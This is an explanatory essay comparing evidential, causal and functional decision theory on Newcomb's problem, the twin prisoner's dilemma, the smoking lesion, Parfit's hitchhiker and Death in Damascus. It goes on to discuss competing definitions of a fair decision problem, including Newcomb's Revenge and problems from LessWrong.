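# Newcomblike decision problems and what makes a decision problem fair

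## What Newcomblike problems are and how three decision theories handle them

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what she believes and wants. Nearly everyone who works on it agrees that she should take the act with the highest expected utility. To calculate an act's expected utility, she multiplies the value (or "utility") of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome if she takes the act, then adds up the results. That probability can mean either how likely the outcome is once someone learns that she took the act, or how likely her taking the act would make it. The two usually match in everyday choices, but they differ in Newcomblike decision problems.

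Newcomblike problems are named after a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems*, part of an online guide by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, defines a problem as Newcomblike if the choice correlates with the outcome by any route besides the act's physical effects. There are three such routes. Somebody may have predicted the choice and acted on the prediction. The agent may be dealing with a copy of herself, or with someone who reasons much as she does, who will probably reach the same conclusion. Or a common cause, such as a gene, may influence both what she chooses and what happens to her. A good predictor or a copy in some way reproduces the agent's reasoning, but a gene does not. Much of the dispute between the theories is about whether that difference should affect the choice.

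A Newcomblike problem doesn't require a perfect copy or predictor. Nate Soares, in the blog post *An introduction to Newcomblike problems*, counts any situation in which another agent has even imperfect knowledge of how you decide. Arbital suggests that voting is perhaps the most realistic example. In its *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, Kang loses an election to Kodos by 50,220 votes to 50,833. One more vote for Kang would have changed nothing, which is a familiar reason for calling voting irrational. But if 900 of Kang's supporters stayed home because they all followed that argument, Kang would have won had they voted, since the gap was only 613. The statistician Radford Neal disagrees with this account of voting. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, holds that on the usual assumptions, which leave out most people's actual motives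 for voting, the correct choice is to stay home.

### Three rules for choosing

The main contenders are evidential decision theory (EDT), causal decision theory (CDT) and the much younger functional decision theory (FDT). Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare them by following three agents through the same dilemmas: Eve follows EDT, Carl follows CDT and Fiona follows FDT. Write V for the value of the outcome, E for an expectation and x for whatever the agent has observed. Their rules are then:

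- Eve picks the act *a* with the highest E(V | Obs = x, Act = *a*).
- Carl picks the act *a* with the highest E(V | do(Act = *a*), Obs = x).
- Fiona picks the act *a* with the highest E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = *a*)).

Eve treats her own act as evidence. For each act *a*, she asks what else she would expect to be true if she learned that she had done *a*, and she chooses the act she would be most glad to learn she had done.

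Carl's rule uses the "do" operator from Judea Pearl's work on causal models. Carl draws a graph with arrows running from causes to effects, sets his act to *a* by hand, recalculates everything downstream of it and leaves the rest alone. Two sentences about the Kennedy assassination show how he differs from Eve. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is plainly true, since Kennedy was shot. Most people doubt the sentence "If Oswald *hadn't* shot Kennedy, somebody else *would have*", because it requires a second gunman waiting. Eve evaluates her options with sentences like the first, and Carl uses sentences like the second.

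Fiona also uses "do", but at a different place in the graph. She regards her deliberation as computing a mathematical function that takes her beliefs P, her graph G and her observations x as inputs and produces a choice. She sets the *output of that function* to *a*, then recalculates everything that depends on the output, including her own act and possibly somebody else's prediction of that act.

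Fiona tracks what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence, which they explain with calculators. Suppose two working calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, are both computing 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, the other almost certainly does too. Neither display causes the other; they match because both devices compute the same sum. Two systems that compute the same function subjunctively depend on that function. If both calculators are pink, that is a mere correlation, because buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. In her imagined scenarios, Fiona keeps subjunctive dependence and drops mere correlations. Eve keeps both, and Carl keeps only links that run through the effects of his act.

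This reasoning requires Fiona to suppose something impossible. A function's output on a given input is necessary, so when she imagines her function returning a choice it doesn't return, she's imagining something as impossible as 6288 + 1048 equalling 3159. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossibles. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason with them, nor a general method for working out what depends on what in Fiona's graph. Kocurek, though a causal decision theorist, is less worried about the problem. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek argues that most people don't know what function their deliberation computes. For them, "the function I use, whichever it is, returns this choice" is a contingent claim, so they can suppose it true without supposing anything impossible. The difficulty returns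 for an agent that does know its function, such as a program with access to its own source code, but Kocurek thinks it can be solved there too.

All three decision theories give the same answer when an act causes everything that correlates with it, so telling them apart requires a case where something correlates with the act for another reason.

### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Nothing the agent does now can change the contents.

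Eve reasons that if she takes only box B, it is 99% likely to be full, so her expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she takes both boxes, box B is 1% likely to be full, so her expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She therefore takes only box B.

Carl knows that his act has no effect on what is in box B. Let q be his probability that it's full. Taking only box B is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The second option is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so Carl takes both. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so Carl usually finds box B empty.

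Fiona gets the same numbers as Eve, but her method is closer to Carl's. Like him, she intervenes, but on the output of her decision function. The predictor based its forecast on a model of how Fiona decides, and if her function returned "two boxes", an accurate model would have returned that too. So the chance of a full box is 99% if her function returns "one box" and 1% if it returns "two boxes", and she takes one box. When she imagines deciding differently, she imagines a competent forecast differing too, though she doesn't believe her choice sends a signal back in time.

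The predictor needn't be anywhere near this good. With these prizes Eve's sums favour one box as soon as the accuracy passes 50.05%. What matters more, at least for Fiona, is *how* the predictor does it. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe a predictor who looks only at eye colour, in a world where 99% of blue-eyed people take two boxes. A blue-eyed Fiona who knows this takes both, because the forecast no longer depends on how she decides. (So does Eve, provided she knows the colour of her own eyes: her choice then tells her nothing further about the box.)

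Carl's argument is still strong. Whatever is in box B, he gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, so two-boxing is said to "dominate". Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this comparison already assumes Carl's way of imagining alternatives, since it changes his act and holds the forecast fixed. That's true, but Fiona's comparison also assumes her way of imagining them. Some causal theorists add that the problem is unfair because it rewards irrational people. They can also grant that it is worth preparing for. On the view set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box beforehand, even though the act of taking one box remains irrational.

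Neal considers two kinds of predictor. One that works from statistical patterns could exist today and be accurate enough that Eve and Carl would choose differently. Neal argues that people who think through such a case in concrete detail should see that taking both boxes is right. A near-perfect predictor, in Neal's view, would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. If a simulation can be conscious, the person deliberating can't tell whether she is the original or the simulation, and the simulation's choice determines what goes into the box. In that case Carl should take one box too, on purely causal grounds. Fiona would ask whether the statistical predictor's patterns reflect her reasoning or only facts about her such as her eye colour.

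### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In this problem, the correlation comes from the agent's psychological twin. The two sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. They know that they reason alike, but they can't communicate.

The philosopher David Lewis showed that this is a version of Newcomb's problem. The twin's cooperation corresponds to the full box, and defecting earns an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does. So Carl defects, his twin does too, and each leaves with $1,000. Eve cooperates because cooperating would be excellent evidence that her twin had cooperated. Fiona cooperates because one function determines both choices, and she would rather have it return "cooperate" twice than "defect" twice. If their twins are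 exact, Eve and Fiona each get the million.

The twin case doesn't require an alien forecaster, so it tends to come up when people complain that Newcomb's problem is far-fetched. Causal theorists still think defecting is right, because cooperating is a sign that the twin cooperates but does not cause the twin to do so. Neal agrees with them.

### The smoking lesion

So far Eve and Fiona have made the same choices. They should choose differently in the smoking lesion problem, because the correlation between smoking and cancer comes from a common cause rather than a prediction. In this imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer. A lesion makes people love smoking and, separately, gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000, and she can't observe whether she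 has the lesion.

Suppose, for simplicity, that smokers have the lesion and abstainers don't. Eve's figures are then the same as in Newcomb's problem, $990,000 for abstaining and $11,000 for smoking, so she abstains. Carl also reasons as he did in Newcomb's problem. His chance of cancer is the same either way and smoking adds $1,000, so he smokes. Only Fiona needs a new graph. The lesion was there before she deliberated and contains no model of her deliberation, so she smokes because changing the output of her function doesn't change her chance of cancer.

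Yudkowsky and Soares defend Fiona's different treatment of the lesion and the predictor by pointing out that Carl would also treat them differently if he could act early enough. Before the predictor makes her forecast, he would sign a contract binding him to take one box, but he would refuse a contract never to smoke, since it wouldn't protect him from anything. Carl can reply that the early contract *causes* the forecast, while nothing he does once he faces the boxes can affect it. The example shows that the two problems differ in a way even Carl cares about, but not that the difference remains once the predictor has left.

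The smoking lesion is usually taken to refute EDT, but EDT's defenders have a good reply, the tickle defence, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by giving them a craving, which they can feel. Once Eve knows whether she feels the craving (the "tickle"), her choice gives her no further evidence about whether she has the lesion. Her probability of cancer then no longer varies with what she does, so EDT, properly applied, favours smoking.

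Arif Ahmed endorses this defence in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Wolfgang Schwarz, discussing the book in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, says the defence works only if Eve believes that the lesion operates through desire and knows her own desires. Schwarz is less sure about the second condition, because maximising expected utility requires an agent to choose in line with her desires, and she might do that without knowing what they are. In his version of the story, a gene produces a craving so strong that carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. Eve lacks the gene but doesn't know it. Not smoking would be excellent news, so she abstains, apparently for no good reason. Schwarz isn't fully convinced that the story is coherent.

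The defence also has a drawback. If Eve's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires makes her choice uninformative about the lesion, it may make her choice uninformative about the predictor's forecast too, and then she takes two boxes. Eells accepted that result. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* defends the idea with models of how an agent's beliefs shift as she deliberates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the reconciliation can fail if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than she does. Eve could then smoke because she feels her cravings, but take one box because she can't see everything the predictor saw.

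Yudkowsky and Soares concede most of this. They note that if everyone reasoned like Eve, nobody would smoke and there would be no correlation, so the statistics in the story are misleading for her. They recommend that philosophers drop the smoking lesion, and they base their case against EDT on a blackmail problem instead.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Carl loses money in Newcomb's problem, and Eve perhaps does worse in the smoking lesion problem. Both do badly in Parfit's hitchhiker. An agent is dying in the desert when a selfish driver offers her a lift into the city, on condition that she withdraw $1,000 on arrival and hand it over. Nothing will force her to pay once she's there, but the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. The agent values her life at $1,000,000 and cares only about her own interests, so keeping a promise has no value for her in itself.

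If Carl reaches the city, he sees that paying can't affect a rescue that has already happened, so he keeps the money. This time Eve does the same. She has observed that she is in the city, so learning that she had refused to pay wouldn't make her think she was still in the desert. She would conclude that the driver had misread her. But both can foresee this while still in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them there.

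Fiona pays. Eve and Carl consider only worlds in which they have reached the city, then compare acts. Fiona instead uses the observation that she is in the city to identify which output of her decision function she is choosing, then considers everything that depends on that output, including the driver's judgement of her face in the desert. If the driver is wrong 1% of the time in either direction, a function that returns "pay" has an expected value of 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010, and one that returns "refuse" has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. In effect, she is choosing a policy, a rule for what to do on each possible observation.

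Many people share the intuition that she should pay. This intuition may be weak evidence for FDT, because the same structure appears in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where the predictor fills box B only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Fiona leaves the $1,000 behind even when she can see the million, and most people find that bizarre. Kocurek lists it among FDT's counterintuitive verdicts. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this reaction to the framing, and suggest that paying in the hitchhiker problem appeals to people partly for moral reasons, since refusing betrays someone who saved your life. That seems right, but it weakens the hitchhiker problem as evidence for FDT about as much as it helps defend FDT's verdict on the transparent boxes.

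### Death in Damascus

The last standard case is a different kind of problem for CDT, because Carl can't settle on an answer. Death meets a man in Damascus and says he will come for him tomorrow. Death will go to the city written in his appointment book, which was filled in beforehand using a perfect prediction of where the man will be. The man can stay in Damascus, or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000. If he and Death end up in different cities, he survives, which is worth $1,000,000 to him.

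Eve stays, because she would die either way and fleeing would also cost her $1,000. Fiona stays too, because the entry in the book depends on what her decision function returns.

Carl holds Death's location fixed while he varies his own. Let d be his probability that Death will be in Damascus. Staying is worth (1 − d) × $1,000,000, and fleeing is worth d × $1,000,000 − $1,000. If he is 90% confident that he'll stay, he's 90% confident that Death will be in Damascus, so staying seems worth $100,000 and fleeing $899,000. But once he decides to flee, he expects Death to be in Aleppo, and staying looks better, so either decision gives him a reason to reverse it.

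The philosopher James Joyce has proposed a solution in which Carl keeps adjusting his beliefs until neither city looks better than the other. That happens at d = 0.5005, and Carl may then go to either. Levinstein and Soares find this hard to accept, because Carl now pays to flee almost half the time although he knows that he'll die wherever he goes. At that point he also values each option at $499,500, when the most he can actually get is nothing.

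An example from Ahmed makes the problem clearer. Life is now worth $1,000, travel is free, and someone offers to sell Carl a random coin for $1. Death can't foresee how the coin will land, so letting it pick the city would give Carl a 50% chance of living. Carl values the coin at $499 and the better of his two cities at $500 or more, so he declines. Kocurek doesn't accept that such cases count against CDT, and causal theorists can truthfully say that wherever Death finds Carl, he would have lived had he gone to the other city, given what was already in the book. But that is an uncomfortable defense of someone who turned down a 50% chance of survival to save $1.

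Fiona's easy answer also depends on the details of the story. In the version on the Alignment Forum's wiki page *Death in Damascus*, Death foresees fatal accidents rather than following people around, and the best policy depends on how he decides whom to warn. Staying is clearly best under one rule, but under another the agent should go to the safest place she can find, such as near an emergency room, because people disposed to do that die less often in the first place.

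Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors often claim one theory outperforms another without defining a measure of performance. Yudkowsky and Soares define theirs as the average utility an agent would get if she faced the dilemma repeatedly. The amounts below use that measure and count death in the desert or at Death's hands as zero.

| Problem | Eve (EDT) | Carl (CDT) | Fiona (FDT) | Where they part |
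|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box: $990,000 | Two boxes: $11,000 | One box: $990,000 | Whether the chance of a full box varies with the choice |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Cooperates: $1,000,000 | Defects: $1,000 | Cooperates: $1,000,000 | Whether the twin's choice varies with the agent's |
| Smoking lesion | Abstains and forgoes $1,000; smokes if the tickle defence works | Smokes: $1,000 more at the same risk of cancer | Smokes: $1,000 more at the same risk of cancer | Whether smoking counts as bad news about the lesion |
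| Parfit's hitchhiker | Refuses to pay: $10,000 | Refuses to pay: $10,000 | Pays: $989,010 | Whether the agent takes her arrival in the city as settled |
| Death in Damascus | Stays: $0 | No stable choice; with Joyce's repair, flees about half the time: about −$500 | Stays: $0 | Whether Death's location varies with the choice |

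## Definitions of a fair problem

Carl ends up with less than Fiona in four of the five problems above. That counts against CDT only if the problems were fair to him, because for any decision theory somebody can invent a problem that rewards people for not following it. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagines a superintelligence that offers a parent $1,000 in box A or $2,000 in box B. It can read minds, and it will kill the parent's daughter unless the parent takes whichever box comes first in the alphabet *because* it comes first. Taking box A to save the girl doesn't work, since that is still choosing by consequences. In a gentler version, box A contains a million dollars only if a predictor expects the agent to choose alphabetically.

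People who choose alphabetically do very well in the alphabetical box problem, and an AI that could rewrite its own code would be wise to become an alphabetical chooser before facing it. But this doesn't make alphabetical order a good way to make decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a problem can punish any decision procedure, including FDT, so no theory outperforms the others everywhere. They hope that FDT does at least as well as its rivals on all *fair* problems. For that claim to mean much, the definition of "fair" has to exclude the alphabetical box problem without simply excluding every problem where FDT loses.

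Yudkowsky starts from the idea that a problem is fair if doing worse than others on it reflects badly on an agent's rationality. Bad luck doesn't count, so the agent must do worse systematically and be able to foresee it. But smokers in the smoking lesion problem can foresee that they will die far more often than abstainers, even though they would have run the same risk if they had abstained. So a usable definition has to take into account what determines the payoffs.

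### Which facts about the agent may count

Yudkowsky looks at a problem's *mechanism*, meaning the series of steps that determines what each agent gets, and asks which facts about the agent those steps use. A problem is

- *algorithm-invariant* if, for a given decision, no step depends on how the agent reached it;
- *decision-determined* if no step depends on anything about her except her decision-type, the sort of choice she makes in a decision that she faces earlier or later in the problem;
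- *action-determined* if no step depends on anything about her except what she has already done.

Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, since what an agent has done shows what sort of choice she makes. The reverse is false, because Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined. At 7am the Predictor fills box B if the agent is the sort of person who will take one box, and at 8am she makes her choice. Both steps depend only on her decision-type, but the first happens before she has done anything. The alphabetical box isn't even algorithm-invariant.

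Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem also fails the test, because he specified in a footnote that the Predictor leaves box B empty if she expects the agent to decide by flipping a coin. Someone who takes only box B because of a coin flip therefore does worse than someone who takes only box B after thinking about it. Yudkowsky fixes this by assuming that the agent has no coin or that the Predictor can foresee how it will land. The version preferred on Arbital also has a predictor who can foresee coin flips, for the same reason.

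Another possible remedy is to list "flip a coin" as a third option with its own payoff. The Predictor would then respond only to what the agent picks from the list. It's a little worrying that this works, because it suggests that the line between *what* an agent chooses and *how* she chooses depends partly on how somebody wrote down her options. Adding an option doesn't make the alphabetical box problem fair, at least in the version with the daughter, because the superintelligence there rejects anyone who picks "let the alphabet decide" for the sake of its consequences.

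Yudkowsky uses an example about two vaccines to show why we should look at the mechanism instead of using the simpler check of whether people who made the same choice got the same payoff. Everyone who has taken vaccine A was sick for a week, and everyone who has taken vaccine B was sick for a month. Going by this record, the payoff depends only on the choice, and A is better. But suppose there are two genotypes. Vaccine A makes everybody sick for a week, while B makes people of the first genotype sick for a month and people of the second sick for only a day. By coincidence, nobody of the second genotype has ever tried B.

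If no one knows about the genotypes, no one is foolish to choose A. If people know all the facts, including their own genotype, then choosing A is foolish for those of the second genotype but not for those of the first, although they all make the same choice and spend the same week in bed. The problem isn't decision-determined, even though the record of choices and outcomes suggests it is, because the mechanism uses a fact about the agents besides their decision-type. A record can also show different outcomes for the same choice when the mechanism treats the agents alike. For example, if the Predictor fills box B for one-boxers only 90% of the time, some of them get a million and others get nothing.

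The example also shows that the definition, read literally, is strict enough to exclude any problem in which the outcome depends on the agent's genes or health, as it often does in ordinary life. It excludes the smoking lesion, so Fiona's advantage over Eve there isn't an advantage on a decision-determined problem. Yet Yudkowsky calls some of the people in the vaccine story foolish. The obvious repair is to compare agents only with others of the same genotype, so that each group faces a decision-determined problem. Smokers then do better than abstainers by $1,000, both among people with the lesion and among people without it.

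Carl will want to extend this repair. He can argue that if it's right to compare people with the same lesion status, it's also right to compare people with the same amount in box B, and among those the two-boxers always do better. Yudkowsky would answer that the contents of the box depend on the agent's decision-type, while her genes do not. But Carl regards his decision-type as one more fixed fact about himself, much like a gene, so anyone who accepts the definition of a decision-determined problem has already taken a side in that dispute.

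### Carl, Gloria and the best possible score

Yudkowsky describes an agent that nobody can beat for each of two classes of problem, action-determined and decision-determined. For action-determined problems, that agent is Carl. Everything in these problems that depends on the agent depends on something the agent has done, so being the sort of person who takes an action has no effects beyond those of taking it. Carl takes all of those effects into account, so nobody can systematically do better than him if he knows the mechanism.

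On decision-determined problems, no agent can do better on average than an imaginary woman called Gloria. Let f(d) be the expected utility that the mechanism gives to an agent of decision-type d. Gloria knows f, finds the d for which f(d) is highest, and chooses as an agent of that type would. Any rival, whatever theory she follows, also has some decision-type e and so gets f(e), which can't be higher than the maximum. She may still get luckier on one occasion. In Newcomb's problem the values of f are the same as Eve's sums, so Gloria takes one box. On action-determined problems Gloria does what Carl does, so she does no worse than him. If Carl could bind himself before the Predictor made her forecast, without knowing exactly which problem was coming, he would resolve to do whatever Gloria would do.

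Yudkowsky explains Carl's losses with a story about buttons. Randy can press a brown button for $1,000 or an orange one for $10,000, but pressing the orange one also cancels a $1,000,000 deposit due in his bank account on Wednesday. If for some reason Randy can't consider the deposit when he decides, he presses orange and loses it. Yudkowsky thinks Carl is in much the same position in Newcomb's problem, because his decision-type affects what is in the box but he doesn't consider this when he decides. Carl would reply that Randy's button *causes* the loss of the deposit.

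The proof that nobody beats Gloria is sound, but it's close to true by definition, so its premises matter more than its steps. One premise is that the same f applies to every agent. If the mechanism mapped decisions to payoffs more generously for everyone else than for Gloria, she could choose perfectly and still come last. The ban on using facts about the agent other than its decisions prevents this. Whether a problem respects this ban becomes doubtful when it contains a simulation of one named theory.

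The proof also assumes that Gloria already knows f, whereas real agents have to work it out. Her existence shows that a decision-determined problem has a best score that anyone could reach by choosing well, but not how to reach it. Fiona matches Gloria only if Fiona's graph is correct. Yudkowsky claims that no agent beats Gloria on these problems, but doesn't claim that she is rational.

### The two definitions from 2017

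Yudkowsky's *Fair problem class* (January 2017) calls a class of problems fair if payoffs depend only on agents' choices and policies, and not directly on their algorithms. For example, offering $10 for X and nothing for Y is fair, but offering $10 for X only to people who chose it because X comes before Y in the alphabet is unfair. According to Arbital's guide for philosophers, a problem can be fair for FDT even if the payoff depends on how the agent is disposed to behave in any situation, as long as it depends on nothing else about the agent's code.

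The guide also suggests that each decision theory has its own class of fair problems, in which payoffs depend only on what the theory takes into account. For CDT, that means physical acts and their effects. For a version of LDT in which programs reason about each other by proof, a payoff may depend on whether others can *prove* that a program behaves a certain way, even though this might be provable for one program and not for another that behaves identically. This helps explain why the two sides mean different things by "fair", but it also means that agreeing on a single definition would settle much of the argument in advance.

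The FDT paper defines fairness more narrowly. Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". They don't consider this definition finished, and their claim that FDT is the best general-purpose theory depends on someone formalising fairness satisfactorily.

The requirement of accurate beliefs is easy to defend, because without it any theory could win with the right choice of lie. The discussion beneath *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026), a blog post in defence of FDT, includes a problem in which someone tells the agent that option A pays $10 and option B pays nothing, when the reverse is true. Eve, Carl and Fiona all lose, while "Bad Decision Theory", which recommends the opposite of whatever CDT does, wins. The phrase "in the dilemma at hand" is harder to interpret, as Parfit's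 hitchhiker shows.

### Testing the definitions on Parfit's hitchhiker

In Parfit's hitchhiker, people whom the driver doesn't expect to pay never reach the city, so their fate depends on a choice they don't get to make.

This is a problem for the 2010 definition, because Yudkowsky allows the mechanism to refer only to decisions that the agent "does definitely face" at some point. Someone who dies in the desert never faces the decision in the city. Yudkowsky agrees that the hitchhiker problem isn't purely decision-determined, but he gives different reasons. How readily people blush may depend on how they reason, and some people may sincerely believe that they will pay and then not pay. He suggests that Gloria could handle the problem if the driver were an ideal predictor. That seems to conflict with his own rule, because an ideal driver would never take refusers to the city, so they would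 never face the decision.

Whether the hitchhiker problem is fair under the FDT paper's definition depends on what "behaviour" covers. If it covers only what the agent actually does, the problem is unfair, because the people left in the desert never actually refuse to pay. If it includes what they *would* do in the city, the problem is fair. Yudkowsky and Soares presumably intend the broader reading, since they count the hitchhiker among FDT's successes and mention in a footnote that their preferred version of FDT selects a whole policy. They also require accurate beliefs, which excludes people who are wrong about whether they will pay.

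Arbital's definition handles Parfit's hitchhiker most easily. A policy specifies what the agent would do in the city whether or not the agent ever gets there, so a driver who responds only to that part of the policy treats all agents fairly.

None of the definitions removes the difficulty about blushing. If people who reason like Fiona have more honest-looking faces than other people who would also pay, the driver's decision depends partly on how they reason. Yudkowsky replied in 2010 that real people are neither perfectly transparent nor perfectly opaque, and asked "what is the use of objecting that real life is unfair?" That is a good reason to want a theory that can handle such drivers, but it doesn't show that the hitchhiker problem is a fair test, since an unfair problem can be realistic.

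A causal theorist might say that the driver is responding to the agent's face, and that an ideal Carl would control his face. Arbital replies that people don't have that much control, so what they would do in the city affects how they look in the desert. The source of the driver's information matters, because if he looked up the agent's reputation online, he would be responding to past acts. The problem would then be action-determined, and Carl would have an ordinary causal reason to pay, since paying would help him get lifts in future.

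### Newcomb's Revenge

To count the hitchhiker problem as fair, a definition has to let payoffs depend on what an agent would do in a situation she never reaches. But such a definition may also let payoffs depend on what she would do in a different problem altogether. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes a case called Newcomb's Revenge. It again has two boxes, and the transparent one holds $1,000. A demon has tried to find out what the agent would do in the *ordinary* Newcomb's problem. The demon has put a million dollars in the opaque box if she would take both boxes there, and has left it empty if she would take only one.

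Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, since their choice has no bearing on the demon's forecast. If the demon is right, people who would two-box in the ordinary problem, like Carl, leave with $1,001,000, and people who would one-box, like Fiona, leave with $1,000. Schwarz sees no reason to call this less fair than the ordinary problem, because in both a demon rewards people for a disposition.

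The 2010 definition excludes Newcomb's Revenge because the agent never faces the ordinary problem, and the FDT paper's definition excludes it because the ordinary problem isn't the dilemma at hand. Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated the case, describing a mind reader who pays $1,000,000 to anyone she expects to two-box in Newcomb's problem. They respond that, whatever theory people follow, a game can punish them for sensible behaviour in some other game, so losing such a game is no evidence against a theory. Arbital's guide, however, lets a fair problem depend on the agent's dispositions "in any situation". Newcomb's Revenge looks fair by that standard, which would mean that Fiona can lose to Carl on a problem that is fair by her own side's definition.

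The phrase "dilemma at hand" has some justification, though it may look like an excuse invented to protect FDT. The hitchhiker's decision in the city is one branch of the hitchhiker problem, while Newcomb's problem isn't a branch of Newcomb's Revenge. But the two can be made branches of a single game. Suppose the agent knows in advance that she will face Newcomb's problem if a coin lands heads and Newcomb's Revenge if it lands tails, and that the forecasts are perfect. One-boxing in Newcomb's problem then earns her $1,000,000 on heads and $1,000 on tails, an average of $500,500. Two-boxing earns $1,000 on heads and $1,001,000 on tails, an average of $501,000. The combined game is fair on the broad reading of "behaviour", and two-boxing earns $500 more on average. If Fiona chooses a policy for the whole game, she also two-boxes and earns as much as Carl. She earns less only if she decides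 what to do in Newcomb's problem without considering that a demon might reward her for doing something else.

### Does a mirror image cancel the Revenge?

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* bases its defence of FDT on this last point, in reply to the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who had used Newcomb's Revenge against the theory. The post compares theories only on problems where the predictor simulates the agent's choices without access to her decision theory, and where the agent knows everything about the set-up, including what simulations of her it might contain. Under these rules, the demon's simulated Fiona knows that she may be in Newcomb's Revenge, so she two-boxes, and the real Fiona collects $1,001,000. The real Fiona loses only if the simulated one wrongly believes that she is in the ordinary problem, so the post classes Newcomb's Revenge as a problem that relies on deception.

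This is only partly convincing. Schwarz's demon doesn't need to simulate anyone, because she could read the agent's past statements instead. The post notes that people reveal the rules they follow by writing long blog posts about them. In that case nobody has a false belief, and only the phrase "in the dilemma at hand" excludes the Revenge. A commenter under the post raises a further difficulty, Neal's point that Carl should also one-box if he might be a simulation. Rules that protect Fiona from the Revenge may therefore also remove much of her advantage over Carl.

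The post's other argument, which works even if the Revenge is admitted, is that every problem that relies on deception has a mirror image. In "Newcomb's Apology", the predictor again looks at what the agent would do in the ordinary problem, but fills the opaque box if she would take only one box there. Fiona leaves with $1,001,000 and Carl with $1,000. The post proposes to score each theory by giving every problem a weight and adding up the weighted payoffs. If the Revenge and the Apology have equal weights, they cancel exactly, and only the ordinary problem still separates the theories.

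The two problems are mirror images, but that doesn't show how often anyone would meet either one. Schwarz thinks that without more information about the world, nobody can say whether one-boxers or two-boxers would do better overall. Not knowing which problem is more likely is a weak reason to give them exactly equal weight.

Fortunately for Fiona, she doesn't need exact equality. Let n, r and a be the weights of the ordinary problem, the Revenge and the Apology. With the post's payoffs, Fiona's lead over Carl is

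$999,000 × n + $1,000,000 × (a − r)

which is positive whenever r exceeds a by less than 0.999n. The Revenge can be somewhat more common than the Apology without changing the result. But if the Apology never occurs and the Revenge is as common as the ordinary problem, Carl comes out slightly ahead, as he would against a Fiona who always one-boxed in the coin-toss game.

The result therefore depends on what the world is like. A commenter on Schwarz's blog argues that people constantly offer each other trust or power after judging their character, whereas vengeful demons are rare. This seems broadly right, and it favours Fiona more than equal weights would, since an employer who hires someone for being the sort of person who would keep a promise elsewhere resembles the predictor in the Apology. But people often judge character by track records, which Carl can build up for causal reasons. Another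 commenter points out that real people also care about integrity and about each other, so many everyday cases that look like Newcomb's problem may not be examples of it once utilities include those concerns.

Using weights also changes what FDT recommends. A reply under the post pairs a "Mini Newcomb" problem, with prizes of $1 and $1,000, with a "Bloody Revenge" problem, in which the prizes are $1 million and $1 billion and the outcome depends on the agent's choice in Mini Newcomb. If Fiona cares about both equally, she two-boxes in Mini Newcomb, giving up a likely $1,000 for the billion. The reply concludes that Newcomb's problem has no answer in isolation, and that applying a decision theory requires specifying which problems are relevant and how much each one matters. Weighting keeps Fiona from losing to Carl, but "FDT takes one box" is then a claim about a world in which problems like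 Bloody Revenge are rare enough to ignore.

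## Problems that strain the definitions

A definition can exclude Newcomb's Revenge by mentioning only the dilemma at hand. In 2012 drnickbone, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, came up with two problems that this wording doesn't exclude. Both involve Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT), the forerunner of FDT. TDT and FDT give the same advice here, so Fiona can stand in for the TDT agent. The predictor is called Omega and always tells the truth.

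### Simulating one agent and paying another

In the first problem, box A holds $1,000 and the agent may take box B alone or both boxes. Omega has simulated a TDT agent facing the same problem, rather than trying to predict what this particular agent will do. It has put $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent took only box B, and nothing if the simulated agent took both. Omega tells the agent all of this except what the simulated agent did.

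The simulated agent runs Fiona's algorithm, so she reasons as she does in Newcomb's problem, takes only box B and gets $1,000,000. Carl can follow her reasoning, so he knows that the simulated agent took one box and box B is full. He and Eve each take both boxes and get $1,001,000. If box A held $999,000 instead, Fiona would still take only box B, and the others would get almost twice as much as she does.

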